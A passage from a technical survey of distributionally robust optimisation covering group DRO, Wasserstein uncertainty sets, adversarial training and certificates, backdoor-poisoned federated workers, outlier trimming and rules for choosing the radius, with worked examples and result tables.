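|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling faces (watermark), symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast), symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
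| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points in five of the nine cases, but by less than 3 points on blond hair, and it lowered it on one version of the smiling faces. Perfect fit was again a problem for DFR, because in most cases the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. On the follicles, where there were 93 retraining images per group and the network classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly, DFR gained 22.7 points. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data.

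The study's "average group accuracy" counts all four groups equally, so it rises when a tiny group improves and can't directly show how much average accuracy falls for each point the worst group gains. In the asymmetric datasets, however, it can be used to work out how accuracy changed in the three larger groups, which held 99% of the training data. If the minority was the worst group before correction, group DRO lowered the mean accuracy of the other three by at least 3.6 points on Squares, 7.8 on smiling faces and 3.7 on tumour tissue. They lost between 0.08 and 0.19 points for each point the worst group gained, somewhat more than on the original benchmarks.

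Having only two validation images per group also makes it hard to choose a model. On the symmetric smiling faces, group DRO reached 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with automatic labels, many of which were wrong for the minority groups. Better labels cannot explain that difference, and Delzer and Bender attribute such differences to the tiny validation groups. The original Waterbirds benchmark avoids this problem because its validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, but few real applications would have such a set.

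Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the study's nine cases. It generates new images for the sparse groups instead of reweighting the existing ones. But the teacher model that stood in for a human expert was trained on balanced data, so the method had information that the others lacked.

### Sets with two radii

Jo and colleagues put a separate ball around each group's data, as Liu and colleagues do for workers. Their hierarchical uncertainty set has one radius for the group proportions and another for change within each group:

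{ Σⱼ pⱼ Qⱼ : D(p, q) ≤ ρ, and W∞(Qⱼ, Pⱼ) ≤ εⱼ for every group j }.

Pⱼ is the training distribution of group j, and Qⱼ is a shifted version of it. The distance W∞ limits how far any example can move, whereas the Wasserstein-1 distance limits the average movement. A divergence would only reweight the images already in a group, so it could not add albatrosses to a group that contains only ducks. With W∞, each image can move to new positions in the network's last hidden layer, but its label stays the same.

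In each training step, the algorithm first moves an example's hidden representation in the direction that raises its loss most, up to a distance εⱼ. It then updates the group weights using this higher loss and adjusts the network. For small radii, this adds approximately εⱼ times the size of the loss gradient to each example's loss, so training favours a network whose losses change little when the representation changes.

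The within-group radius is εⱼ = ε/√nⱼ, where nⱼ is the size of the group. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's radius is therefore about eight times the largest group's. The other radius, ρ, is infinite in all the experiments because the researchers assume no reliable knowledge of future group proportions. *TPO* (2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, instead defines a finite group radius around the training proportions and combines it with separate uncertainty sets for changes in the prompts and in the preferences within each group.

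Jo and colleagues tested the within-group radius by changing only the minority group between training and test. In the shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In the shifted CelebA, no blond men wear glasses in training, and all of them do in the test. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

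| Method | Waterbirds | Shifted Waterbirds | CelebA | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.7, 90.6 | 94.9, 91.7 | 92.6, 89.3 | 92.4, 59.8 |
| DFR | 97.0, 90.2 | 96.3, 89.2 | 90.6, 80.7 | 90.5, 50.3 |
| Hierarchical set | 92.6, 90.8 | 94.6, 93.7 | 92.7, 90.4 | 91.3, 72.1 |

On the original datasets, the hierarchical set does about as well as group DRO on both measures. On the shifted CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is 12.3 points higher and its average accuracy 1.1 points lower, an exchange rate of 0.09 points lost per point gained. The gain is large compared with the variation over three runs, but the test group is small because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses. The hierarchical set's worst-group accuracy is still 18 points lower on the shifted version than on the original.

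Raising ε consistently improved worst-group accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds, and CelebA showed a similar trend. A single Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset did much worse at every radius tested, because it cannot change the proportions of the groups. (The researchers choose ε with a heuristic, and Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn a separate radius for each group instead.)

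### Group-level uncertainty on income data

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar method on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups combine three categories of race with the two income classes. The training data contain every level of education equally often, while the test data keep the natural proportions. The method lets the group weights range over the full simplex and applies a penalty γ to movement within each group, so a smaller γ means more robustness. The table gives means over ten runs.

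| Method | Mean accuracy of the six groups | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.547 | 0.082 | 0.915 |
| DRO without groups | 0.517 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| Group DRO | 0.695 | 0.561 | 0.257 |
| Group DRO with within-group uncertainty | 0.715 | 0.613 | 0.193 |

The first column, which the paper calls average accuracy, counts all groups equally, although one group contains 64% of the people and two contain about 1% each. Robustness appears to improve the average on this measure. A model that always predicts a low income would score 0.5 in this column, 0 on the worst group and 1 on the gap, and the first two methods score close to that. On the natural mix of people, such a model would be right 76% of the time, because 76% have low incomes.

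The paper doesn't report the new method's accuracy on the natural mix, but the group figures imply that it is between about 0.61 and 0.81. Ordinary training probably reaches about 0.78, so the new method may have lowered accuracy by as much as 17 points or raised it slightly. Because the groups depend on the label, balancing the two income classes might have achieved part of the gain, but the study didn't test this.

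Across values of γ from 0.0001 to 8, the mean accuracy of the groups stayed above 0.70 and worst-group accuracy stayed above 0.58. Konti and colleagues conclude that γ needs little tuning. The flat result also makes it harder to attribute the gain to a particular amount of robustness. It may be due to the algorithm, which moves each example by 100 gradient steps of fixed size. When γ is small, the number of steps may limit the movement more than the penalty does, so reducing γ further changes little. A very large γ should reproduce group DRO.

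### Groups that cannot improve

Some of the worst group's errors may be impossible for any model to remove. The original Waterbirds dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, so more than a third of its remaining error came from the incorrect labels.

Irreducible error in one group can also make protecting that group raise the loss of the others by more. Suppose group A has a loss of w² and a 90% share of the data, while group B has a loss of (w − 1)² + 0.5. Training for the worst group gives w = 0.75, where both losses are about 0.56. Minimising the larger *excess* loss instead, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss it could achieve, gives w = 0.5. A's loss is then 0.25 and B's is 0.75, and the average loss is 0.30 instead of 0.56.

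Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, use excess loss for patients who have had different medical tests, since some tests reveal much less about the outcome than others. They estimate each group's best achievable loss by cross-validation, then lower the estimate to allow for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would give the group too little weight. On medical datasets, their method reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. Only part of this improvement comes from replacing loss with excess loss, because the method also gives each group its own encoder and encourages the sharing of learned information between groups.

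## Does a larger radius protect against an attacker?

Writers on DRO use the word "adversarial" in three senses, and a larger radius has a different effect in each:

- An imagined adversary chooses the group weights in the inner maximisation. Nobody is attacking the model, and a larger radius protects against more weightings by definition.
- A real attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, for example by slightly changing the pixels of an image. A larger radius helps only if the uncertainty set contains altered inputs.
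- A participant in training sends corrupted data or updates. A larger radius can make this worse, because it gives more weight to whichever worker has the highest loss.

These senses are easy to confuse. Jiao and colleagues call the worst-case weights the "adversarial distribution" and write that a larger Γ improves "adversarial robustness", but the plots they cite show performance on the worst worker, not resistance to an attack.

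### Altered inputs and Wasserstein balls

A change too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. An uncertainty set that only reweights groups or examples gives no direct protection, because all its distributions consist of the original images. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, note that divergence sets work when the possible data points are fixed, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over new points.

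The same distinction applies to whole clients in a federated network. In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025) calculate how badly an existing model could perform on a new network of clients. Their divergence set covers networks with the same types of client in different proportions. Their Wasserstein set also covers new types, such as coastal residents who photograph the sea when the original clients all live in the mountains.

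The Wasserstein distance measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. If d is the distance that each piece of probability moves, the distance of order p is

W_p(P, Q) = min over ways of moving P to Q of [average of dᵖ]^(1/p).

At p = ∞, the distance is the length of the longest move. A ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the training data. For classification, researchers usually treat a change of label as an infinitely long move, so the attacker can alter only the input.

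In a W∞ ball, every data point has its own allowance of ε, and moving one point leaves the others' allowances unchanged. The worst distribution therefore moves each point separately to the position where its loss is highest:

worst-case loss = average over the data of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ].

Training a model to minimise this quantity is called adversarial training. The radius is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) states this equivalence and then studies the ball of order 2, which instead limits the average squared change across inputs.

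At the same radius, an attacker with a limit on average movement can do more damage than one with a limit on each input. Suppose a classifier correctly labels four images that lie at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 from its decision boundary. With a radius of 1, a W∞ attacker, who can move each image by at most 1, can push two of them across the boundary, for an error rate of 50%. A Wasserstein-1 attacker, who can move the images by 1 on average, has four units of movement to divide among them. Moving the nearest three across takes three units, and the last unit moves a third of the remaining image's probability across, so the error rate is 83%. For a Wasserstein-2 attacker, it is 76%. A guarantee for either the Wasserstein-1 or Wasserstein-2 ball also covers an attacker with the same limit on each input, though it may be pessimistic.

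Adversarial training only approximates the worst case. A common method changes the input in several gradient steps that raise the loss, and returns the input to the permitted range after each step. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the exact worst change is NP-hard for networks with the widely used ReLU activation, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Training at radius ε therefore doesn't prove that the model withstands every change of size ε.

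### What a certificate guarantees

Sinha and colleagues make the problem easier by using the penalty form. They replace each example's loss with

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ loss(z) − γ × (distance from z₀ to z)² ],

where a larger γ means less robustness. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, this maximisation has a single peak that gradient steps find quickly. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

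The penalty also provides a certificate, meaning an upper limit on the worst-case loss that the user can compute. With high probability, and for every radius ρ,

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average of φ on the training data + sampling error.

Here ρ limits the average squared movement of the inputs, and the certificate is tightest when ρ equals the average squared movement that the penalty produces. Suppose that the loss rises by 1 for each unit an input moves, and γ = 5. Each input then moves by 0.1, and φ exceeds the original loss by 0.05. At ρ = 0.01, the square of that movement, the certificate allows for an increase of 0.10 before sampling error, which equals the true worst case. At ρ = 0.04, it allows for 0.25, while the true figure is 0.20.

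The guarantee applies to the average loss over a distribution, so it doesn't show that any particular input is safe. The bound also includes a term for sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n with sample size n but grows with the model's complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the certificate leave out the sampling error.

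On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, ordinary training and all the adversarial methods they tested reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images, so robustness at these radii reduced accuracy only slightly. Their method withstood small attacks better than the alternatives but did worse against large ones. A large radius requires a small γ, and the inner problem may then have several peaks, so the method loses its guarantee.

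In *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data*, Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues (2020) adjust γ during training instead of fixing it, and let federated workers compute the altered inputs on their own data. They still need a lower limit on γ to keep the inner problem easy to solve, which restricts how much robustness a user can ask for.

### Does accuracy have to fall?

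Researchers have disagreed about whether protection against altered inputs must reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Mehrabi and colleagues report that Aleksander Madry and colleagues saw accuracy fall, while Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve it when training data are very scarce. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues argued that extra unlabelled data can reduce the trade-off. Mehrabi and colleagues assume unlimited data to separate the effects of limited data from any trade-off in the problem itself.

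For linear regression with squared loss and a Wasserstein-2 ball, they prove that

worst-case error = ( √(ordinary error) + ε‖θ‖ )²,

where θ is the vector of coefficients. Large coefficients make predictions more sensitive to changes in the inputs, so robust training shrinks them. For example, suppose that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true coefficients have length 1 and the noise has variance 1. The table shows the model with the lowest worst-case error at each radius.

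| Radius ε | Coefficients as a share of their true size | Ordinary error | Worst-case error | Worst-case error of the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

As the radius grows, ordinary error rises slowly at first and then quickly, like the average loss in the two-group example. Above a radius of about 0.71, the best robust model ignores its inputs and always predicts zero, so no attacker can affect it, but it is also useless.

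Classification can behave differently. Suppose that the data in each of two classes are normally distributed, with uncorrelated features of variance 1. One feature has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 100 weaker features have means of 0.2 and −0.2. The best linear classifier using all 101 features has an error rate of 1.3%.

If the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.3, that classifier's error rate rises to 72%, because the changes more than cancel each weak feature. The most robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature. Its error rate is 24% under attack and 16% without one, so its accuracy without an attack is nearly 15 points lower than the other classifier's.

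If the attacker is instead limited to a total Euclidean distance of 0.3, there is no trade-off. The attack reduces every linear classifier's margin by the same amount, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also the most robust, with an error rate of 2.6% under attack. This attacker is much weaker, since changing all 101 features by 0.3 is a Euclidean distance of about 3, but the same classifier is best at any Euclidean radius. Mehrabi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a Wasserstein-2 ball.

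They also study networks with random first-layer weights and 250 to 1,000 hidden units. Wider networks had lower ordinary and worst-case error, but the trade-off between the two remained. Accuracy therefore falls in some problems but not others, even with unlimited data, and the type of change the attacker can make matters as much as its size.

### Accuracy on a standard image benchmark

*RobustBench* (2020) compares defences on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The benchmark applies AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, and adds results from attacks designed for particular defences. *RobustBench* warns that some defences only make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

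*Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024. The top model, whose training included 50 million synthetic images, correctly classified 93.27% of unaltered images and 71.07% of attacked ones. An attacker could therefore make it misclassify about 24% of the images it normally got right. Newer models may do better.

These figures don't show whether accuracy must fall. A change of 3% rarely alters what a person sees in a photograph, so a classifier that worked as people do could have nearly the same accuracy with and without an attack. The gap may come from today's models and training methods rather than from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and protection. The leaderboard also compares different models at a single radius, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the radius grows.

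### Protection for inputs can harm groups

Training against altered inputs can make a model rely more on misleading features such as the background. Suppose a background feature always equals a feature of the object in the training data. A linear model can then put a coefficient of 1 on the object feature, or 0.5 on each feature, and make the same predictions on that data.

An attacker with a Euclidean limit of ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε, but the second model's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the changes between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the background. If the background later stops matching the object, half of that model's prediction depends on a useless feature.

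*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) finds this effect in linear regression when the attacker's changes are limited in Euclidean distance or in their absolute sum. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change both the object and background features by the full amount, so using the background gives no advantage. The effect returns if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the object feature, because the background feature then needs a smaller coefficient and the same change to it affects the prediction less.

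Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, especially those trained with Euclidean limits. A larger radius for altered inputs may therefore reduce accuracy on waterbirds on land, the group that a larger radius for group weights protects. Jo and colleagues' hierarchical set uses both radii.

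### Why a malicious worker attracts weight

Under DRO, an attacker who takes part in training can increase its influence by reporting a high loss, which it could not do under fixed weights. A larger radius allows a larger increase. The inner maximisation uses each worker's loss but not its data, so it can't distinguish a hospital with unusual patients from a worker with poisoned data. If both report a loss of 1.2 and have the same prior weight and bounds, DRO treats them identically.

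Jiao and colleagues tested this with a backdoor attack, which trains a model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the attack. In each experiment, one malicious worker added the pattern to a small part of its data and changed the labels. It could also inflate its training loss. The table shows the attack's average success rate in percent. The standard deviations ranged from 1.6 to 4.2 points.

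| Method | SHL | Person Activity | Chest accelerometer | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38.15 | 33.25 | 55.39 | 82.04 |
| ASPIRE with equal, fixed weights | 36.21 | 34.32 | 52.14 | 83.18 |
| Agnostic (full simplex) | 68.63 | 43.66 | 75.81 | 90.04 |
| DRFA-Prox (penalty) | 21.23 | 27.27 | 30.79 | 63.24 |
| ASPIRE-EASE (CD-norm) | 9.17 | 22.36 | 14.51 | 45.10 |

Moving from FedAvg to the full simplex raised the attack's success rate by 8 to 30 points across the four datasets. On SHL, the same move raised the worst worker's accuracy by 8 points when all the workers were honest. The CD-norm set reduced the success rate to below FedAvg's on every dataset, by 11 to 41 points.

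That reduction probably came from a prior that gave the attacker less weight, as Jiao and colleagues say. The radius alone can't explain it. FedAvg gave all the workers equal weight in these tests, and if the CD-norm set had also started from equal weights, a malicious worker with the highest loss could only have gained weight. But Jiao and colleagues don't report their prior, and they didn't test FedAvg with the same prior weights. Doing so would show whether the CD-norm set adds any protection beyond the prior.

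They also don't report the success rate at different values of Γ, or the honest workers' accuracy during the attacks. The second omission matters most on Fashion MNIST, where each of the three workers holds images of a different type of clothing. Giving the malicious worker less weight could also make the model worse at recognising that worker's type of clothing.

### How the prior and the caps limit influence

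In the CD-norm set, a worker's weight can't exceed its prior weight plus its bound, however high a loss it reports. The next table compares the largest weight one of four workers can reach by reporting an extremely high loss. In the second column, all four workers have equal prior weights. In the third, the server distrusts that worker and gives it a prior weight of 0.05. The CD-norm row uses Γ = 2 and a bound of 0.1 for each trusted worker and 0.02 for the distrusted one.

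| Uncertainty set | Largest weight, prior of 0.25 | Largest weight, prior of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius zero | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| CD-norm | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| l1, radius 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Capped ratio, radius 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| KL, radius 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Full simplex | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving a worker a low prior doesn't help under the full simplex, which ignores the prior. The capped-ratio set is useful here because a worker that starts with little weight can't gain much, which is also why that set gave little protection to small groups.

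**These limits fail if the prior gives the attacker too much weight.** The CD-norm set also has lower limits, so a malicious worker with a prior weight of 0.4 and a bound of 0.1 always keeps at least 0.3, even if its loss is low. If the prior is based on reported sample sizes, a worker can gain influence by overstating how much data it has. The caps apply to each worker separately, so if an attacker controls two of the four workers with equal prior weights, their combined weight can rise from 0.50 to 0.60 at Γ = 2, and to 0.70 at Γ = 4.

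The caps in ASPIRE-EASE also depend on each worker applying its assigned weight. Workers apply the weights themselves when they calculate their local updates, and the server then treats all their copies of the model alike, so a worker that ignored its weight could exceed its cap. The backdoor tests cover poisoned data and inflated losses, but not a worker that breaks the update rule in this way.

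Strict limits also reduce protection for honest workers with unusual data. If the server applies a strict limit to the hospital with unusual patients, the hospital's weight can't exceed 0.07, even when the model fails on most of those patients. The server needs information other than the loss to distinguish the hospital from an attacker. It could, for example, check a sample of each worker's data, but federated learning is often used to avoid sharing data.

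A related problem affects the guarantees of Najafi and colleagues, which rely on the losses that clients report when a model is evaluated. A client that under-reports its loss could make the model appear safer than it is.

### Outliers in centralised data

Mislabelled or corrupted examples cause the same problem when all the data are in one place. With the capped-ratio set, the worst-case loss is the mean loss over the fraction θ of the data with the highest losses. If 1% of the examples are mislabelled and have the highest losses, they receive 2% of the weight at θ = 50%, 10% at θ = 10% and all of it at θ = 1%. A larger radius means a smaller θ, so it can make the model fit the mislabelled examples instead of a neglected group.

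In *DORO* (2021), Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar found that DRO performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, and identified outliers as one cause. Their method therefore discards the examples with the highest losses, up to a chosen share of the data, and then applies DRO to the rest. The radius controls how much weight the remaining difficult examples receive, and the share discarded reflects how much of the data the user suspects is corrupt.

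Trimming by loss can also remove the group that needs protection. If the 56 images of waterbirds on land have the highest losses in the Waterbirds training data, discarding 2% of the images removes all of them, and no radius can then restore their influence. Discarding fewer images would keep some of them but might also leave corrupted images in the data.

Outliers cause a different problem for Wasserstein balls, because a few distant points can require a large radius. If a ball around corrupted data contains the clean distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the clean loss. When the corruption is small, this argument can justify the federated method that Sadeghi and colleagues propose for both untrusted data and altered inputs. But if 1% of the points have moved by 100 units, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the clean and corrupted data can be as large as 1. A ball with that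 radius also allows every point to move by one unit, which could hide most of the useful signal.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) also adds a second parameter. Its distance ignores a chosen share of the probability before measuring how far the rest has moved. In this example, a share of 1% would let the method ignore the distant points and use a much smaller radius for the others. The user still has to estimate how much of the data is corrupt, and the distance alone can't show whether a remote point is an error or a rare but genuine case.

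## Can the radius be set before training?

A user can calculate a radius before training, either from the sample size or from an assumption about which groups the model must work for and which changes it must withstand. Rules based on sample size treat the data as a random sample from an unknown true distribution and allow for sampling error, so the radius shrinks as the sample grows. A radius based on a group's share or an expected change doesn't shrink with more data.

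### Covering the true distribution

The most cautious rule makes the radius large enough for the uncertainty set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper limit on the trained model's true loss.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, apply this rule to a Wasserstein-1 ball around N independent samples. They assume that extreme values are very rare, which holds for any bounded data. If the data have m dimensions, the probability that the sample lies further than ε from the true distribution is then at most

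c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(m, 2)), for ε up to 1.

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how rare extreme values are, and the case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula. Setting this bound equal to β (0.05 for 95% coverage) and solving for ε gives the radius:

ε = [ log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) ]^(1/max(m, 2)).

With more than two dimensions, the radius shrinks as N^(−1/m). The table shows how slow this is, assuming the rule gives a radius of 1 for 100 samples.

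| Samples | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

In 100 dimensions, reducing the radius to 0.5 would take about 10³² samples. The confidence level matters much less, because β appears only inside the logarithm. In ten dimensions, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the radius by at most 9%.

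Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that this radius is too conservative in practice, for three reasons. The constants are loose, so the ball is larger than 95% coverage requires. A ball can also give a valid upper limit on the loss even if it misses the true distribution. Finally, the formula uses the number of samples but not their values. They recommend choosing the radius by resampling or cross-validation instead. Martin and Belgioioso still used coverage in 2026 to derive their guarantee for control, which is why their theoretical sample requirement was so large.

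With extra assumptions, a smaller radius can be enough for the set to contain the true distribution. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Its set keeps these functions fixed and changes only the noise, which excludes many unrealistic distributions. The radius shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the user must know or estimate the functions.

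### Coverage for groups and categories

Coverage is much easier when the only uncertainty is how often each of k categories occurs, as with the shares of labelled groups. Here and in the rest of this section, the chi-square divergence is

Σⱼ qⱼ (pⱼ/qⱼ − 1)²,

without the factor of ½ in the version used earlier. As *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) notes, a radius in the halved version corresponds to twice that radius without the factor.

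For n samples in k groups, the radius that gives 95% coverage is approximately the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n. Waterbirds has four groups and 4,795 training images, so the radius is 7.81/4,795, or about 0.0016. At this radius, the weight of waterbirds on land can rise only from 1.2% to 1.6%, so training would be almost the same as ordinary training.

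This method doesn't extend to continuous data. Every distribution in a KL ball around a sample gives positive probability to individual data points, but a continuous distribution gives each point zero probability. The ball therefore doesn't contain the true distribution at any radius.

### Bounding the loss without covering the distribution

An uncertainty set can fail to contain the true distribution and still give a reliable bound on the loss. In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) demonstrates this with a shop that orders 30 items when demand can take k possible values. Each of 1,000 simulated trials involved drawing 30 demands, building an uncertainty set around them and checking whether the true expected loss lay between the lowest and highest expected losses under distributions in the set.

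With the radius set for 95% coverage of the distribution, this range contained the true loss in 99.6% of trials for k = 5 and in all trials for k = 10, 15 and 20. Lam then used one degree of freedom instead of k − 1, because the aim was to estimate a single number, the expected loss, rather than k probabilities. With that radius, the range contained the true loss in between 94% and 96% of trials. For k = 20, the second radius is about an eighth of the first. In large samples, a set that small would contain the true distribution less than 0.1% of the time.

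Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, develop this approach for problems in which the user also chooses a decision. Their radius is ρ/n. For a smooth divergence on the scale used here, the small-radius formula given earlier puts the worst-case loss of a decision at

average loss + √(ρ/n) × standard deviation of the loss,

plus an error that is small compared with 1/√n. This is the usual statistical confidence limit, so ρ comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A two-sided 95% interval needs ρ = 3.84. An upper limit alone needs only ρ = 2.71, the 90% point, because errors in the other direction no longer matter.

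Suppose 1,000 examples have an average loss of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The radius for an upper limit is 0.0027, and the worst-case loss is 0.60 + 1.645 × 0.40/√1,000, or about 0.621. With 100,000 examples, the radius is 0.000027 and the worst-case loss is 0.602. The allowance for sampling error shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of dimensions.

Setting ρ = 3.84 gives a 95% interval when the chi-square divergence is defined without a factor of 1/2. Applying the same value to the halved divergence would double the effective radius and give a 99.4% interval.

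The theory assumes a single best decision and a large sample. Duchi and colleagues tested the two-sided intervals in simulations with 1,250 runs per sample size. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the interval contained the lowest achievable true loss. The target was 95%.

| Problem | 20 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio of 20 assets | 75.2 | 91.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 |
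| Stock ordering | 30.1 | 77.7 | 92.8 | 94.7 |
| Tail risk with very heavy tails | 29.0 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 66.9 |

The heavy-tailed problem needed 100,000 samples to reach 94%, partly because the set only reweights observed outcomes and so cannot allow for a loss larger than any in the sample. Ordinary confidence intervals based on the normal distribution were closer to the target in most of the small-sample tests.

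### Keeping the best decision plausible

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, base the radius on the smallest Wasserstein ball that contains at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, for which the truly best parameters are optimal. The radius of this ball varies from sample to sample, so they use its 95th percentile.

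Estimating a mean is the simplest case. Under squared loss, the best estimate for any distribution is its mean, so the rule depends on how far the sample must move for its mean to equal the true mean. The smallest such move shifts every point by the same amount, so the distance is the size of the error in the sample mean. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, this error is below 1.96/√n in 95% of large samples. The radius is therefore 0.196 for 100 data points and 0.0196 for 10,000.

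With ten uncorrelated dimensions, the corresponding radii are 0.43 and 0.043. The radius still falls by a factor of ten, whereas the coverage radius in ten dimensions falls by only 37% over the same range. Blanchet and colleagues explain that the best parameters are a fixed list of numbers, while a whole distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom. (Their own δ is the average squared movement, so it equals the square of these radii and shrinks as 1/n.)

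In linear regression, where a Wasserstein-2 ball acts as a penalty on large coefficients, the rule also sets the penalty's strength λ, which equals the radius. For the square-root lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, one of their formulas is

λ = (π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n,

where d is the number of inputs, 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ gives percentage points of the standard normal distribution. At 95% confidence with 1,000 examples, λ is about 0.30 for 100 inputs and 0.40 for 10,000. The user doesn't need to know how noisy the labels are. In their experiments, this kind of rule performed about as well as cross-validation without having to train the model repeatedly.

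For linear and logistic regression, the guaranteed loss at this radius is, with high probability, within an amount proportional to 1/√n of the lowest achievable true loss. This guarantee covers estimation from a random sample and does not extend to any particular group.

### Protecting every group above a minimum share

Another approach starts with the smallest group that the practitioner wants to protect. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services that don't know which group each user belongs to. The uncertainty set is therefore defined by reweighting individual examples, and the practitioner specifies only a minimum group share α.

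Let P be the distribution of all the data and P_k the distribution of group k, whose share is at least α. Group k's examples are part of the whole, so P must be at least α times P_k everywhere. The ratio z = P_k/P is therefore between 0 and 1/α. If α is at most one half, as it must be when there are two or more groups, z − 1 is never further from zero than 1/α − 1. The chi-square divergence is the average of (z − 1)² under P, which gives the radius in the paper:

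r = (1/α − 1)².

A ball of this radius contains every group's distribution, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of the worst group. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore limits every group's loss without requiring group labels.

This radius is larger than necessary. Since z averages 1 under P, the divergence also equals the average of z², minus 1. Because z is at most 1/α, z² is at most z/α, which averages 1/α. The divergence is therefore at most 1/α − 1, a bound that *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves for every distribution whose ratio to P is at most 1/α. A group of share α that doesn't overlap with the others has exactly this divergence, so no smaller radius works for all groups.

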